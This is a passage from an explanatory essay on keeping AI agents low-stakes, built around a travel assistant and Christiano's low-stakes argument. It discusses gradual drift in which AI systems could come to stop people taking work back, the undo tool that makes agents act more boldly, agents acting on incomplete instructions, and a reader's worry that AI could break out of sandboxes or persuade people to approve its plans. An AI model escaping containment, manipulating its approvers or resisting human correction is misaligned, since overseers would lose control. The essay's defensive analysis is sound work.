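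The check also has to work. Wang and Qi describe a model that scored sets of training data on their company's platform. It was supposed to give a lower score when a few examples dominated a set. In 40 test runs with different degrees of imbalance, the version in use returned 0.250 every time and reported no error. People had assumed the model worked because it always returned a score.

Wang and Qi suggest an easy test, which is to remove what a check is supposed to detect and see whether the result changes. The travel firm could similarly put a few false notices in a test queue and count how many its staff catch. This wouldn't reveal mistakes nobody thought of, so the firm would still need to compare the assistant's records with complaints and refunds.

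### Getting worse in a thousand small steps

Christiano himself pointed out in 2021 that things can go very badly even if every decision is low-stakes. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause enormous trouble there if people didn't understand where the steps were leading.

For example, suppose the travel assistant gradually comes to favour hotels whose booking systems respond quickly. Each choice makes a trip about $3 worse, and no customer complains. After three years, the small hotels that took bookings by phone have closed, and the employees who knew those hotels have left. The firm could switch the assistant off, but it would no longer have the knowledge or the suppliers to plan trips as it used to.

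In the interview with Filan, Christiano calls this kind of decline, in which "the world will gradually drift off the rails", his default picture of how AI could go wrong. He compares people in that position to someone who is rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates but never finds out why nothing happens. People may find it hard to take the work back from AI systems because no other way of doing it is as efficient and because the systems may by then be able to stop them.

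This doesn't refute the low-stakes argument, because the argument still requires a good training objective, and an objective based on customers' complaints would miss this decline. But it shows that limiting losses over 30 days is not enough to make an agent safe for years. Noticing and correcting mistakes has to include understanding the combined effect of the agent's decisions.

The travel firm could protect that ability by having its staff plan some trips each month without the assistant and comparing the results. A whole society has no similar group of people who work without AI, so this objection is harder to answer for AI systems in general than for one firm's assistant.

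### When undo encourages mistakes

Bhatia and Neuman suggest that easy, reliable recovery may make developers careless. Since users dislike constant requests for confirmation, a developer may let an agent act on weaker evidence once its mistakes are easy to undo. The developer gains a smoother product, but other people may be harmed by the extra mistakes. They present this as a hypothesis they haven't measured, and note that researchers still debate whether safety devices such as seat belts have a similar effect on drivers. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, an undo tool made several agents more willing to act, which is evidence of a related effect in the agents themselves.

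Suppose the travel assistant makes 1,000 changes a year without asking and gets 1% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $50. The annual loss is $500. The firm then adds an undo tool that reduces the loss per mistake to $10, so it lets the assistant make 10,000 changes a year without asking. If the error rate stays the same, the annual loss rises to $1,000. The time saved may well be worth more than that, but the firm would have been wrong to expect the undo tool to reduce its losses to $100.

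The premise therefore has to hold for the number of actions the agent takes after the undo tool is available. Bhatia and Neuman also propose recording every reversal against the agent that made it necessary, as aviation safety programmes record near misses. This would help a firm notice a rising error rate. But if reversals count against an agent's reputation, its developer has a reason to leave small mistakes uncorrected.

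### Making the premise true

A firm can put limits on an agent to reduce the losses the agent might cause, though each limit also has a drawback.

| Restriction | How it reduces the loss | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten customer notices before a person checks | One mistake can't reach everyone | Speed when a storm really does cancel 200 flights |
| A ten-minute delay before sending | Someone can stop a wrong message | Ten minutes in an emergency, and staff time to look at the queue |
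| No access to medical notes | The assistant can't disclose them | Help with dialysis appointments or special meals |

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends dividing permissions more finely, with separate levels for reading, drafting, reversible changes, messages to outsiders and irreversible commitments. Each permission should also specify its scope, purpose and duration. The travel assistant could then read one customer's medical notes while arranging that customer's dialysis, and would lose access afterwards.

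Saving copies before an agent acts seems to help less than these restrictions when much of the agent's work involves other people. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and simulated saving a copy before suitable changes to private files. This removed only one of the 1,904 approval requests in the harmless runs, because few actions were changes of that kind.

Stopping an agent can also cause a loss. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, so a security program stops the process. This protects the user's data, but the user loses the deposit without a chance to negotiate or accept the demand. A firm that counts only the harm its agent does by acting will overlook losses like this. Christiano's ρ includes them because it compares any two outputs,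 one of which may be to stop.

### Do today's agents meet the premise?

Understanding AI's 2025 article *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that narrow permissions are enough. Its author found that approving Claude Code's commands one at a time worked badly, because the requests were often hard to understand and soon became annoying, and began giving blanket permission for common commands. It worked better to limit the agent to the folder it needed, or run it in a sandbox, and then review the finished work.

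According to the article, this is easier with agents than with employees, since a firm can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, with only what that task requires. The firm can then release the result to 1% of users before releasing it to everyone else. These precautions limit the loss without anyone having to approve each step. *Bounded AI might be viable* extends the idea to much more powerful systems, whose large effects would be confined to a chosen field and kept within certain limits there.

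Anthropic's data suggest that people can monitor an agent without approving every action. New users of Claude Code let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, although experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction.

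*Designing for Doubt* (2026) emphasises the dangers of giving agents tools. A chatbot's mistake is usually visible and easy to discard, whereas an agent's mistake can have permanent effects in the world. An agent may also base several later actions on an early false assumption before anyone can correct it.

Agents can't be relied on to limit the damage themselves. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents incomplete instructions and varied how much damage a wrong command could do. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the possible damage was narrow and in 64.0% when it was broad. This is a good reason not to give such agents broad access, and it supports the article's case for limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement.

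These views conflict less than they appear to, because one concerns agents with narrow access and the other concerns agents with broad access. The disagreement is about whether access will stay narrow. The Understanding AI article quotes a warning from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that competition might force companies to cut back on human checks. It replies that banks, hospitals and carmakers already accept slow reviews because serious mistakes are so damaging to them. That is convincing for those industries, but less so for a small software company whose customers want results today. In Anthropic's data, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones.

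The other crux is how capable agents become. One reader of the article objected that a sandbox works only if the AI can't break out of it, and that human approval works only if the AI can't persuade people to approve its plans. The author doesn't expect superintelligence and so considers this a lesser concern. Buhl and colleagues have doubts about the most dangerous superhuman systems, but they think a slightly superhuman research agent could plausibly be low-stakes in a secure datacentre.

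An ordinary firm today can satisfy the premise, but it has to check what its agent can actually reach, as the stray access token at PocketOS showed. The travel firm could look for similar gaps by having someone log in with the assistant's permissions and try to open the backup.
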